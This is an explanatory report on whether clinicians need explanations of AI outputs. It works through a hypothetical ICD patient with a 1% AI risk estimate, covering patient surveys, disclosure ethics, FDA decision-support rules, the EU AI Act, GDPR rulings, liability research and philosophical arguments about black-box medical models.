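In the medical cases, jurors thought first of lives saved and kidneys wasted. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. Jurors valued explanations more for job applicants, who could use them to do better next time, and for offenders, whose records they thought more likely to contain bias.

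The medical votes were less one-sided than they look. For the kidney match, 13 jurors said an explanation was very or fairly important, but only three voted for a system that gave one, so at least ten gave up an explanation they wanted for the sake of accuracy. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reinterprets the juries' findings as ambivalence and points out that explanations can take different forms. One Manchester group objected that with the unexplained system "you can't interrogate the system so can't improve the result".

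The cardiologist can't simply apply these votes to the man's case. The jurors knew for certain which system was most accurate, but she has no good evidence that the 1% is accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues also accept that a simple model sometimes predicts as well as a complex one, as happened with PROFID's data, and then patients don't have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes, because a kidney patient and a stroke support worker spoke in the medical cases, while professionals who would use the systems spoke in the others.

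Patients with skin disease seemed to have the opposite preference. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which explainability carried 26.6% of the weight in patients' choices and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the gap was wider, at 29.5% against 16.0%. In this conjoint survey, patients chose between hypothetical systems that differed in several ways, and the researchers calculated how much each feature affected their choices. These weights depend on the range of options. If the least accurate system offered is still quite good, accuracy will get a low weight even from people who would never accept an inaccurate system.

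In the same survey, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor the clinician could trace how it had reached its decision. In Karger's focus groups, about half the participants had no problem with a black box proven to be superior, while the others wanted someone to be able to reconstruct how it reached a result, partly to clear up mistakes and establish who was responsible.

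No single rule about explanations will suit all these patients. Most of the evidence from health care suggests that people will give up an explanation for a proven gain in accuracy, but a large minority won't, and nobody has studied this choice among patients deciding about an ICD. The cardiologist can ask this man what he wants.

### Less forgiveness for software

Several of PROFID's interviewees said they would be more forgiving of a doctor's mistake than of an AI system's. One found this strange, but explained that they expected more from the AI. The Copenhagen staff had a similar double standard. *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024) also reports it among 16 women at a Swedish hospital where AI was already reading mammograms alongside radiologists. Most of the women thought human error was understandable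 but that technology in health care shouldn't make mistakes. Two pointed out that an AI system repeats its errors.

A patient who expects software to be faultless will misunderstand any estimate of risk. If the man has no ICD and dies suddenly, his family may conclude that the 1% estimate was wrong, but his death alone wouldn't show that. The cardiologist should explain this before the man decides, while it can still affect his choice, because afterwards it would sound like an excuse.

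The Swedish women were clearly willing to accept more false alarms, and the worry that comes with them, to reduce the chance of a missed cancer. Doctors shouldn't assume that people considering an ICD feel the same. A false alarm in breast screening usually means another examination, whereas a man who gets an ICD he never needs has had an operation and lives with the risk of infection and unnecessary shocks. Some patients would gladly accept that to avoid even a small risk of sudden death, but others would not.

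### Whether to mention the AI at all

Nearly every group of patients in these studies wanted to know when doctors use AI. But Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that doctors have no moral duty to tell them, at least when the system only supports the doctor's judgement. He considers and rejects four arguments for such a duty.

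One argument is that patients should be able to refuse the risks AI brings, such as bias and poor performance in new hospitals. Hatherley replies that hospitals should reduce these risks before using a system, or not use it. Asking patients to accept them shifts responsibility away from those who could have fixed the problem. Another argument is that patients have a right to refuse AI because of reasonable worries about its effects on society. He thinks such a right would be far too broad, since patients could use it to refuse any practice that raised similar worries, and hospitals would have to run a second service without AI.

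Some ethicists argue that AI is relevant to consent because many patients would decide differently if they knew it was being used. Hatherley answers that doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and don't tell patients about these. Patients' preferences alone can't create a duty to disclose either. In a homophobic society, many patients might want to know whether their doctor was gay, but she would have no duty to tell them.

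The remaining argument is that using AI without telling patients undermines shared decisions. A system may have values built into it, as when IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments that lengthened life over those that protected its quality. A doctor may also be unable to say why a black box gave its answer. Hatherley replies that a doctor who knows about the built-in values can still discuss the options properly. Hatherley adds that mentioning the AI wouldn't help her explain its answer, and that if its output is the only reason she can give, she has relied on it too much.

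He is surely right that disclosure can't make a bad system acceptable. A cardiologist who tells the man about a worthless model and then follows it has not treated him any better. But the comparison with a remembered lecture works poorly here. The guideline recommends an ICD, while the model's 1% figure is specific to this man and points the other way. If that figure influences the cardiologist's advice at all, the man can't understand or challenge the advice without knowing where the figure came from and how weak the evidence for it is. Those facts are relevant, unlike facts about a doctor's private life. Hatherley's question is also narrower than the cardiologist's, because he asks whether silence is wrong and leaves open whether telling the patient would be better.

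Telling a patient only that the hospital uses AI could lead him to trust it too much or too little. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62.0% of about 12,650 patients were positive about health care facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. The share was 79.7% among self-described AI experts and 46.2% among those who said they knew nothing about AI. If the cardiologist only mentions AI, the man's reaction will depend mostly on what he already thinks of it. She also needs to tell him what this system contributed and how far she trusts it.

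### What to say about the 1%

The man needs to know more about the ICD than about the AI. PROFID's interviewers cite the Dutch Healthcare Institute's criticism that patients often get too little information, or the wrong information, about the device's complications. Lindinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which a minority of patients regretted getting an ICD, and those who said they hadn't wanted one remembered being less involved in the decision. They advise doctors to tell patients whether they are using a model, what part it plays, what data it uses and what its limits are, and to leave room for disagreement.

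The cardiologist might put it like this:

> "I used an AI program to estimate your risk. Its estimate is that about 1 in 100 people like you would die suddenly in the next three years. I can't tell you exactly how it got that number, and we don't have good evidence that it's right. It also didn't take your brother into account. In a large study of people whose hearts pump about as weakly as yours, around 3 in 100 died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest within three years without an ICD. So I'm not relying on the program, and I still think you should consider the device. An ICD can stop a dangerous rhythm, but most people don't need it to do that in the first five years. It won't help your breathlessness. Out of 100 people who have one for three years, about two go into hospital with an infection, two have a problem with the wire and three get a shock they didn't need. Some people want the protection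 anyway, and others would rather not have the device. What matters most to you? You can take time to think, or talk to another cardiologist, and then we'll decide together."

The figures for infections, wire problems and shocks are three times the yearly rates in the Japanese cost study, so a hospital should replace them with its own if it can. The speech is also too long to deliver without a pause, and she would do better to stop after the first part and ask what he has understood. One clinician in the heart-tracing study thought that explanations made patients more anxious nine times out of ten. That is a good reason to ask how much detail he wants, but not to hide that the figure is uncertain.

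With better evidence, she could give him the track record that patients asked for. She might say that the hospital followed 2,000 people whose risk the program put at 1%, and that 22 of them died suddenly within three years. This would mean far more to him than an AUC or a claim that the model is "89% accurate". She should still tell him if those people differed from him in some important way.

If a patient asks why the program gave him 1%, the clinician can show him what it used, such as his age, LVEF and list of drugs. He can't judge the calculation, but he may know that he stopped one of the drugs a month ago. A woman in PROFID's interviews complained that nurses looked up her medicines on the computer instead of asking her.

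## Meeting the legal requirements for review

A cardiologist in the United States or the European Union can generally act on an output that nobody has explained to her without breaking the law. Most legal rules about explanation apply to the company that sells the software, and a few apply to the hospital. But a medical board or court may ask her to justify her decision, and "the program gave him 1%" would be a poor justification.

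### The American exemption

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets all of these criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as an electrocardiograph (ECG).
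- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports health professionals, rather than patients, with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Only the last criterion concerns explanation, and it depends on what the company intends. Nobody has to check whether the cardiologist reviews anything. If the software fails a criterion, the company can still sell it as a device, but the FDA often has to review it first. A doctor may then use it even if its outputs are unexplained. In effect, Congress let the doctor's ability to review the basis for an output replace the FDA's review of the product.

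### What counts as the "basis"

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and companies may satisfy the law in other ways. The FDA recommends that they tell clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits and which inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should flag anything relevant about the particular patient, such as a missing value.

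"Basis" therefore mostly means inputs, development and validation. The FDA applies the same recommendations to complex and secret software, so a black box could qualify if its maker documents it well.

One of the FDA's examples shows that general documentation may not meet the requirements for review. An imaginary program reads a woman's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and states its purpose, intended users and overall performance. The FDA would still treat it as a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs or show that the development and validation data were independent, and clinicians can't see which key variables influenced the recommendations.

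To explain an individual output from a points score, a company could show the points. For a random forest, it would probably add a SHAP display, which can name the key variables without showing how they interact. The FDA suggests that some developers test whether clinicians can use the information they get, but it doesn't ask for evidence that a list of variables accurately reflects how the model works, so a company might satisfy the guidance with a clear but incorrect explanation.

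The FDA also accepts published evidence as a basis for a recommendation. A program that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies can qualify if it gives doctors the full reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for depression does not qualify because it does neither. For a language model, this would mean providing sources that the doctor can check. The guidance does not require the software to let a doctor change an input or dispute the answer.

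### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA's view is that software for urgent decisions can't meet the independent-review criterion, however well its maker documents it, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA therefore considers an alarm for sepsis or stroke a device, even if it uses only information from the patient's record. Epic's sepsis model seems to fit this description.

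The law firm Covington points out that the FDA doesn't define when a decision becomes urgent. In its examples, the FDA continues to actively oversee software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, but doesn't intend to enforce device rules against similar software that predicts "future" events. But the limit can't simply be 24 hours, because the FDA also treats software as time-critical if it predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements.

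The FDA's other reason is automation bias, which it believes gets worse when people have to act quickly. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the agency supports this concern with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute. Newer medical trials show that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but the evidence that urgency makes this worse is weaker. The FDA's policy is still sensible, because a doctor with two minutes to treat a patient can't study a validation report.

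According to Covington, the 2022 guidance also excluded urgent uses from the exemption, but under the criterion about recommendations. The FDA also previously expected software to give a list of options. The larger change in 2026 is that it no longer intends to enforce device rules for software that gives only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

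### Why image software is always a device

Software that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion, and no explanation can make up for that, because the software must meet all four. The Copenhagen knee tool, the chest X-ray classifiers and MAARS would therefore all be devices in the United States. So would software that analyses an ECG trace or a genetic sequence. The FDA counts even an ordinary photograph as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

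A radiologist's written report is medical information. A program can use "LVEF 33%" from a report and remain exempt, but a program that measures LVEF from the ultrasound itself is a device. Using repeated measurements can also make a program a device. A single blood pressure reading is medical information, but the FDA treats five successive intervals between heartbeats from a portable heart monitor as a pattern.

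This distinction makes some sense for clinicians. A cardiologist can compare the LVEF a program uses with the one in the report, but she often can't judge what a network has detected in the texture of a scar.

### When the EU's AI Act will apply to devices

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Most AI medical devices are high-risk because, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, device law requires an outside body to assess them before sale. A model that a hospital builds for its own patients might not be high-risk, since device law can exempt such software from that assessment.

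These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 August 2028. For other high-risk uses, which the Act lists in Annex III, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

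Many devices may remain outside these rules even in 2028. The rules won't apply to a system first sold before 2 August 2028 until the company significantly changes the design, and the company can keep selling new copies of the old version. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but it is unclear whether that includes every system in a public hospital.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also allows the European Commission to limit some duties, including those on transparency and human oversight, where device law gives at least equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. Taylor Wessing describes a separate proposal that would make device law the main set of rules for medical AI. It is not yet clear how much of the AI Act will apply to a new cardiac risk model in 2028.

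### What Articles 13 and 14 require

Article 13 requires companies to make high-risk systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This wording suggests that a system without that ability could still be legal. The article could be read more strictly, because a doctor may be unable to interpret an output without reasons, but courts will have no reason to settle this question for medical devices until the article applies to them.

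Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override it and stay alert to automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The cardiologist would therefore have to be free to reject the 1%, but neither article requires her to wait for an explanation before accepting it.

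Article 4, as the Omnibus amended it, already requires hospitals to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### What patients can demand under the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person can ask for an explanation only if the decision relied on a high-risk system listed in Annex III and had legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. Annex III includes emergency triage of patients and decisions about eligibility for public health care, but not medical devices in general, so a patient whose doctor used an ICD risk model usually has no right to an explanation under this article. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) describes the Act too broadly, as giving patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of medical recommendations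 that involve AI.

Where the right exists, the hospital must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to what patients in PROFID's survey wanted to know, and it doesn't require a full account of the calculation. The Omnibus left Article 86's start date at 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether patients can use the right before then.

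Since August 2026, people have also had to be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system such as a chatbot. Kowalski (2026) notes in *AI Act* that the Commission's guidelines exclude cases where another person passes on the AI's response. This duty therefore doesn't apply when a cardiologist tells her patient the AI's 1% figure.

### Data protection and the 2025 court ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. For such decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Ankolekar points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients can also remove their right to an explanation.

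But a doctor's signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If a hospital routinely refused ICDs to everyone with a predicted risk below 2%, a patient could argue that the score was itself an automated decision. It is uncertain whether courts would extend the ruling to medicine.

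In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 on what explanation people can demand of an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because they had failed an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complicated formula or a list of every step in the calculation would not be enough. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

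This is much like entering a different LVEF to see whether the 1% changes. The ruling's words "actually applied" come closer to requiring a faithful explanation than anything in the FDA's guidance. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the affected person's right to an explanation. However, the explanation is for that person, who can ask for it after the decision, and the ruling doesn't give clinicians a right to one before they act.

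The GDPR rules could also change. Kowalski reported in August 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering a second omnibus law that would amend them.

### What the profession expects

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, adopted a policy in June 2025 that comes closer to demanding explanations. Under the policy, clinical AI tools should provide safety and effectiveness data, along with explanations that doctors can access, interpret and act on. An independent body, rather than the developer, should decide whether a tool is explainable, and explainability should not replace clinical trials. The policy guides the AMA's lobbying but doesn't bind doctors or companies.

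Medical boards have more power because they license and discipline doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards issued guidance in 2024 that makes doctors responsible for how they use AI. Under the guidance, doctors should be able to give a rationale for following an AI recommendation and should document why they depart from one. Following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even when the patient does well.

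The boards expect doctors to give their own rationale. A cardiologist could give a good one for recommending an ICD without knowing how the model reached 1%. Withholding an ICD would be much harder to justify if the model were her only reason, because she would need evidence for following the model over the guideline. The guidance has no legal force by itself, but state boards can follow it in disciplinary cases.

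Some states have added their own rules. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and disclose its use to patients. The law doesn't require anyone to explain the model.

### Liability for following or overriding an output

Courts have decided very few cases about doctors who followed or rejected advice from modern AI. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice generally must show that the doctor failed to act as a reasonably careful doctor would have, and that this caused harm. A doctor who follows accepted guidelines is usually in a stronger position than one who departs from them because of an unproven model. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that this encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm standard care, even when departing from that care on the AI's advice would be better.

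Experiments with members of the public suggest how juries might react. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Accepting the advice made the doctor look more reasonable when the AI recommended standard care, but rejecting it did not have a similar effect when the AI recommended non-standard care.

Rejecting a correct AI output can increase a doctor's legal risk. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 56% when there was no AI and 50% when the AI had missed it too. Fewer sided with the patient after learning how often the AI raised false alarms. The cases were hypothetical and had no judge or opposing lawyers, but the results give doctors a practical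 reason to record a system's known error rate when they override it.

In Europe, national law governs claims against doctors. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a proposed EU law on fault-based AI liability. Claims against manufacturers are becoming easier under a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect seems likely but the technology is so complex that an injured patient would have excessive difficulty proving it, a court can presume the defect. A system's opacity could therefore help a patient's claim against the manufacturer, but it doesn't excuse a careless doctor.

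### The man with the 1% risk

The table shows how the main rules apply to his case in December 2026, assuming that an outside company sells the risk model.

| Rule | Who must comply | Required explanation | Effect on his case |
|---|---|---|---|
| US software exemption | The company, if it wants the exemption | Inputs, development, validation and key variables, for the clinician | Could apply |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The company | Accuracy, limits and how to interpret and oversee the system, for the hospital and its staff | Not before August 2028 |
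| AI Act, Article 86 | The hospital | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision, for the patient | Doesn't cover this model |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The hospital | The procedure and principles applied to his data, for the patient | Only if the score effectively decides |
| US medical boards' guidance | The doctor | Her reasons for following or rejecting the output, for the board | Applies if she practises in the US |

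In the United States, the company has a fair chance of avoiding FDA review. The model uses the patient's age, drugs, kidney function and an LVEF from a written report, and it predicts risk over three years, so the decision isn't urgent. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against some programs, including one that estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant to help doctors and patients plan together. The ICD model is similar, provided its maker discloses the basis of the estimate.

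None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy, so a model that predicts little better than chance, as PROFID's did, could reach the cardiologist's screen without any regulator having tested it. The company would be expected to describe the validation results. If the cardiologist reads them, they should be enough for her to reject the 1%.

The language model is harder to classify. If it writes that the ICD can wait, when implanting one now would also be reasonable, it gives a specific treatment directive and is probably a medical device. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't directly addressed chatbots for clinicians.

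If the cardiologist recommends the ICD, she can tell a medical board that the patient meets the guideline, that his brother died suddenly and that nobody has shown the model to be accurate. Because he is 66, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, will probably pay. Medicare covers a preventive ICD for a patient like him only after he and a clinician have formally discussed the device using an evidence-based decision aid, but it doesn't require the cardiologist to explain the AI.

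In a European hospital, the same model would almost certainly be a medical device that needs outside assessment, because doctors would use it to decide about an operation. Device law requires its maker to show that it performs as claimed and to state its limits. The man probably has no right under the GDPR to an explanation of the model's logic, since his cardiologist makes the decision and doesn't rely on the score. He can still ask the hospital for the personal data it holds about him, which should include the 1% and the LVEF used to produce it. If the hospital has recorded his LVEF wrongly, he can have it corrected and ask his cardiologist to run the model again.

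## Deciding whether questioning the reasoning is a duty

The law generally lets the cardiologist act on an output that nobody has explained to her, but whether she should is an ethical question. Holm (2023) compares two answers in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output only if she gets a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system gave it. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices.

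These views conflict whenever a black box has passed its tests and nobody can explain it, but both could be wrong. Validation may not be enough for the cardiologist, because she also has to check whether the system used the man's recent LVEF, but she may still not need an account of how it arrived at 1%. Several arguments for the Explanation View show only that validation isn't enough, so they don't rule out this possibility.

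A duty to question the reasoning would also require clinicians to ignore the output of any system that doesn't allow such questioning, even if the system is usually right. Anyone who claims this duty exists has to show that the questioning does enough good to make up for that drawback.

### The case for a duty

The simplest argument is about catching errors:

1. Even a validated system gives some wrong outputs, and its overall error rate doesn't reveal which ones.
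2. Clinicians who see the reasons for an output catch wrong outputs that they would otherwise accept.
3. Clinicians must take reasonable steps to avoid acting on wrong outputs.
4. Therefore, they must see the reasons before they act.

The second premise is a factual claim with little support from the trials so far, in which explanations rarely helped doctors reject wrong outputs. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, respond that developers should design better explanations and hospitals should train doctors to use them. That is a good reason to keep working on explanations, but a duty can't depend on explanations that nobody has built yet. The argument is much stronger for inspecting inputs, the least demanding of the four forms of interrogation, because doing so would quickly reveal an outdated LVEF.

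Another argument is that clinicians must know why a program made a recommendation because they are responsible for acting on it. A clinician has to give reasons for what she does to a patient, and "the program recommended it" is a weak reason unless she knows why it did. Holm argues along these lines that clinicians who are responsible for judging the evidence must have the means to judge it. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, add that a doctor who can't tell whether an output involves bias or unusual uncertainty can't properly explain her advice to her patient.

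But the reasons for a decision are different from the reasons for an output. A doctor who acts on a blood test can defend her decision by saying what the test measures, how often it is wrong and how the result fits the patient's symptoms, though few doctors could describe the chemistry. Gundersen and Bærøe call treating AI output like such a test the "ordinary evidence model". They reject it, partly because it is unclear whether the doctor, the hospital that chose the system or its designers are to blame for an error. That is a real problem, but even a perfect explanation of the output wouldn't solve it. To take responsibility, the cardiologist needs to know what a system is for, how well it performs and what it leaves out, and she can learn this by inspecting its inputs and stated limits. Even Lim and colleagues, who favour transparency, accept that citing an accurate black box may sometimes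 be an adequate account of a decision.

Doctors practicing evidence-based medicine are expected to combine the best research with their own expertise and the patient's values. A model's output describes people like the patient, so the doctor has to adjust it for the individual. She can do that only if she knows which factors the model already includes, and Rudin objected to black boxes partly because they hide this. If a brother's sudden death doubled a man's risk, for example, the cardiologist should raise the model's 1% estimate to 2% only if the model hadn't already included that death.

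This is probably the best argument for a duty, but it supports only a modest one. The cardiologist would have to inspect the model's inputs and sometimes change one, but she wouldn't need an account of its reasoning. A list of inputs would show whether the model used family history. If it used something related, such as a referral for genetic testing, she could remove that entry and see whether the figure changed.

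Holm adds that an output, however accurate, can't settle a decision by itself, because the decision also depends on what the patient values. His imaginary patient, Hannah, might refuse a treatment that would stop her doing something she loves. He is right, but the doctor has to learn what Hannah values from Hannah herself, because an explanation of the system wouldn't include it.

Holm rests most of his case on shared decision-making, using an example from Bjerring and Busch. A black-box system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. It puts the removal of both breasts first and lists the likely side effects, but her doctor can't say why the system prefers that operation. The argument runs as follows:

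1. Doctor and patient should decide together, using information that both can weigh.
2. To weigh a recommended treatment, the patient needs to know why it is likely to be better for her than the alternatives.
3. A doctor who relies on a black box can't tell her.
4. Therefore, doctors shouldn't rely on black boxes for decisions that they should share with patients.

Holm accepts that validation alone may justify following a system in other cases.

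The woman needs more than a ranking, but she needs the expected results of each treatment more than an account of the network. Suppose the system put her chance of being alive in ten years at 91% with both breasts removed and 89% with one removed. She could weigh those two percentage points against losing the second breast without knowing how the system calculated them, as patients already do with figures from clinical trials. A SHAP display that gave the most weight to her age and tumour size would help her less. The figures would have to be validated as accurate for women like her.

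A bare ranking differs from an estimate because it may trade length of life against quality of life at a rate the patient hasn't been told. Her doctor needs to find out what the developers designed the system to maximise. If her priorities differ, the doctor has to enter them and run the system again, or set the ranking aside. The breast cancer case is therefore a good argument against following an unexplained recommendation in a shared decision, but not against using an unexplained estimate.

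Lim and colleagues have argued more recently that explanations help doctors improve their judgement. People improve their judgement by examining the reasons for views they don't share, and a model that predicts accurately and shows how it does so gives doctors such reasons. Better judgement benefits patients, so hospitals have a reason to prefer these models. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor favours one treatment and a model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and finds that ethnicity is associated with a genetic risk she had overlooked. With a black box, she would have had to choose between overriding a system that is usually right and abandoning her own view without knowing what was wrong with it.

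They stop short of calling this a duty, and treat transparency as one benefit that a hospital must weigh against others, such as accuracy. Their argument requires the doctor to see the model's reasons, but not to be able to dispute them with the model, because a person can learn from a letter of advice without replying.

However, even a faithful explanation can teach a doctor something false. A doctor who learned from the pneumonia data that asthma protects patients would treat the next patient with asthma worse. Lim and colleagues cite a study in which a model linked the outcomes of some cardiac arrest patients to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. This led to a new score for choosing which patients should get heart-lung support, but it took research that a doctor with a patient waiting couldn't have done. Lim and colleagues' argument is a good reason to use explanations in research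 and teaching, but it doesn't show that a doctor must see one before each decision.

### The case against

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors were justified in using these drugs because there was evidence that they helped. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge AI the same way, so doctors may use a system that nobody can explain if good tests show that it works. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, quote his warning that when explanation takes priority over testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed". A plausible theory about how breast cancer returns long misled surgeons into removing far more tissue than necessary, until trials disproved it.

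The comparison with drugs holds only for an AI system that has been through a trial in which doctors acted on its outputs and patients did better. A drug trial measures the effect of treatment by comparing patients who get the drug with patients who don't. Validation of an AI system usually checks only whether its predictions are accurate. The asthma rule would have passed validation, but acting on it could have killed patients.

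Some defenders of the Validation View do ask for this. Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Holm quotes, want validation to show that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups don't suffer disproportionately. An AUC calculated from old records doesn't show either. Where the stronger evidence exists, London's argument is persuasive, and the clinician mainly has to check that her patient resembles the people in the trial.

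Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar conclusion by way of a theory of knowledge:

1. A person is justified in believing something if she learned it through a reliable process.
2. Developers can show that a system is reliable by testing it, comparing it with other systems and involving experts, without revealing how it works.
3. Therefore, a clinician can be justified in believing an output that nobody can explain.

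They also point out that the process that produces a post hoc explanation may itself be opaque. Someone who doubts the system would then have to ask whether the explanation method is reliable too.

A system can be reliable for one kind of case but not another, and every patient belongs to many kinds at once. A model might be reliable for men who have had a heart attack but not for men whose brothers died young, and a cardiologist's patient may be both. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on clear, well-lit images. In real clinics, many images were blurred, badly lit or off centre, and the system did much worse or couldn't read them at all, so a nurse with a blurred image can't rely on the 90% figure.

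Even on this theory, the clinician has to inspect the inputs and the system's limits. Believing an estimate also doesn't settle what to do. If the cardiologist were justified in believing the 1% estimate, she and the man would still have to decide whether that was low enough to go without an ICD.

Some critics think that requiring explanations would do harm. A post hoc explanation may not reflect how the system reached its output, and clinicians tend to fill the gaps in it with reasons of their own. A doctor looking at a heat map, for example, can easily assume that the system relied on the same feature she sees in the coloured area. Clinicians may then trust an output more without having better grounds to do so. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) therefore advise against using such explanations to justify individual outputs. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*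 (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) reports that Babic and colleagues (2021) also doubt that explanations really improve users' understanding.

Holm replies that a simplified account can still explain something. He compares explanation methods to the ideal gas law, which helps people understand how gases behave even though it ignores the size of the molecules and the forces between them. Physicists know when that law fails, for instance at very high pressure, but a doctor looking at a heat map rarely knows when the map fails. Until she does, it is hard to see why she would have a duty to consult it. The critics' objection applies to the reasons a system displays, including those a language model writes, but not to changing an input, because the clinician then sees how the system itself responds.

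One argument for letting clinicians act on unexplained AI outputs is that human colleagues can't fully explain their reasoning either. An experienced doctor may sense what is wrong with a patient without being able to say how she knows, yet other clinicians may act on her advice, so it seems inconsistent to demand more from software. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024), a systematic review of the debate, lists this as the "double standard argument". *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2023) reports a similar complaint that requirements for explainable AI are ad hoc, given that human decisions are often opaque.

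The comparison with human colleagues does defeat the demand for a complete account of a system's calculation, since no doctor could give one of her own thinking. But a colleague can say what she looked at, respond to a new fact and share responsibility for the decision. Holding AI to the same standard would therefore require the most demanding form of questioning, in which clinicians ask for reasons and dispute them. They can't do this with a risk score, and they can't do it reliably with a language model. A hospital can, however, measure a system's error rate more easily than a colleague's, which partly compensates. A standard based on this comparison also needn't be low. In *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, Kempt, Freyer and Nagel (2022) defend a standard of "local relative explainability" that they consider both ambitious and practicable.

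### Leaving the explanation to the hospital

Theunissen and Browning take a middle position, arguing that clinicians need an explanation of why they should rely on the system, but not of each output. An accuracy figure or a heat map means little to a clinician who doesn't know whether the system suits her patients or whether anyone is checking that it still works. Only the institutions that build and run the system can find this out, so they must do the questioning and give clinicians the answers, including what the system is for, what values shaped its design, how it performs on site and when its next audit is due.

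One of their examples concerns a woman whose cancer had disappeared after gruelling chemotherapy. A system predicted that another round would make a recurrence much less likely, and the staff pressed her to agree to it. They couldn't tell her how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. These facts would have helped her weigh the prediction against the misery of more treatment, much more than a list of Shapley values would have.

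Audits matter because a system's risks change over time. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a model from Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently for this. Theunissen and Browning think the hospitals could defend that choice while they had nothing better, but could no longer defend it eight months later, because by then doctors knew far more about the disease and different people were catching it.

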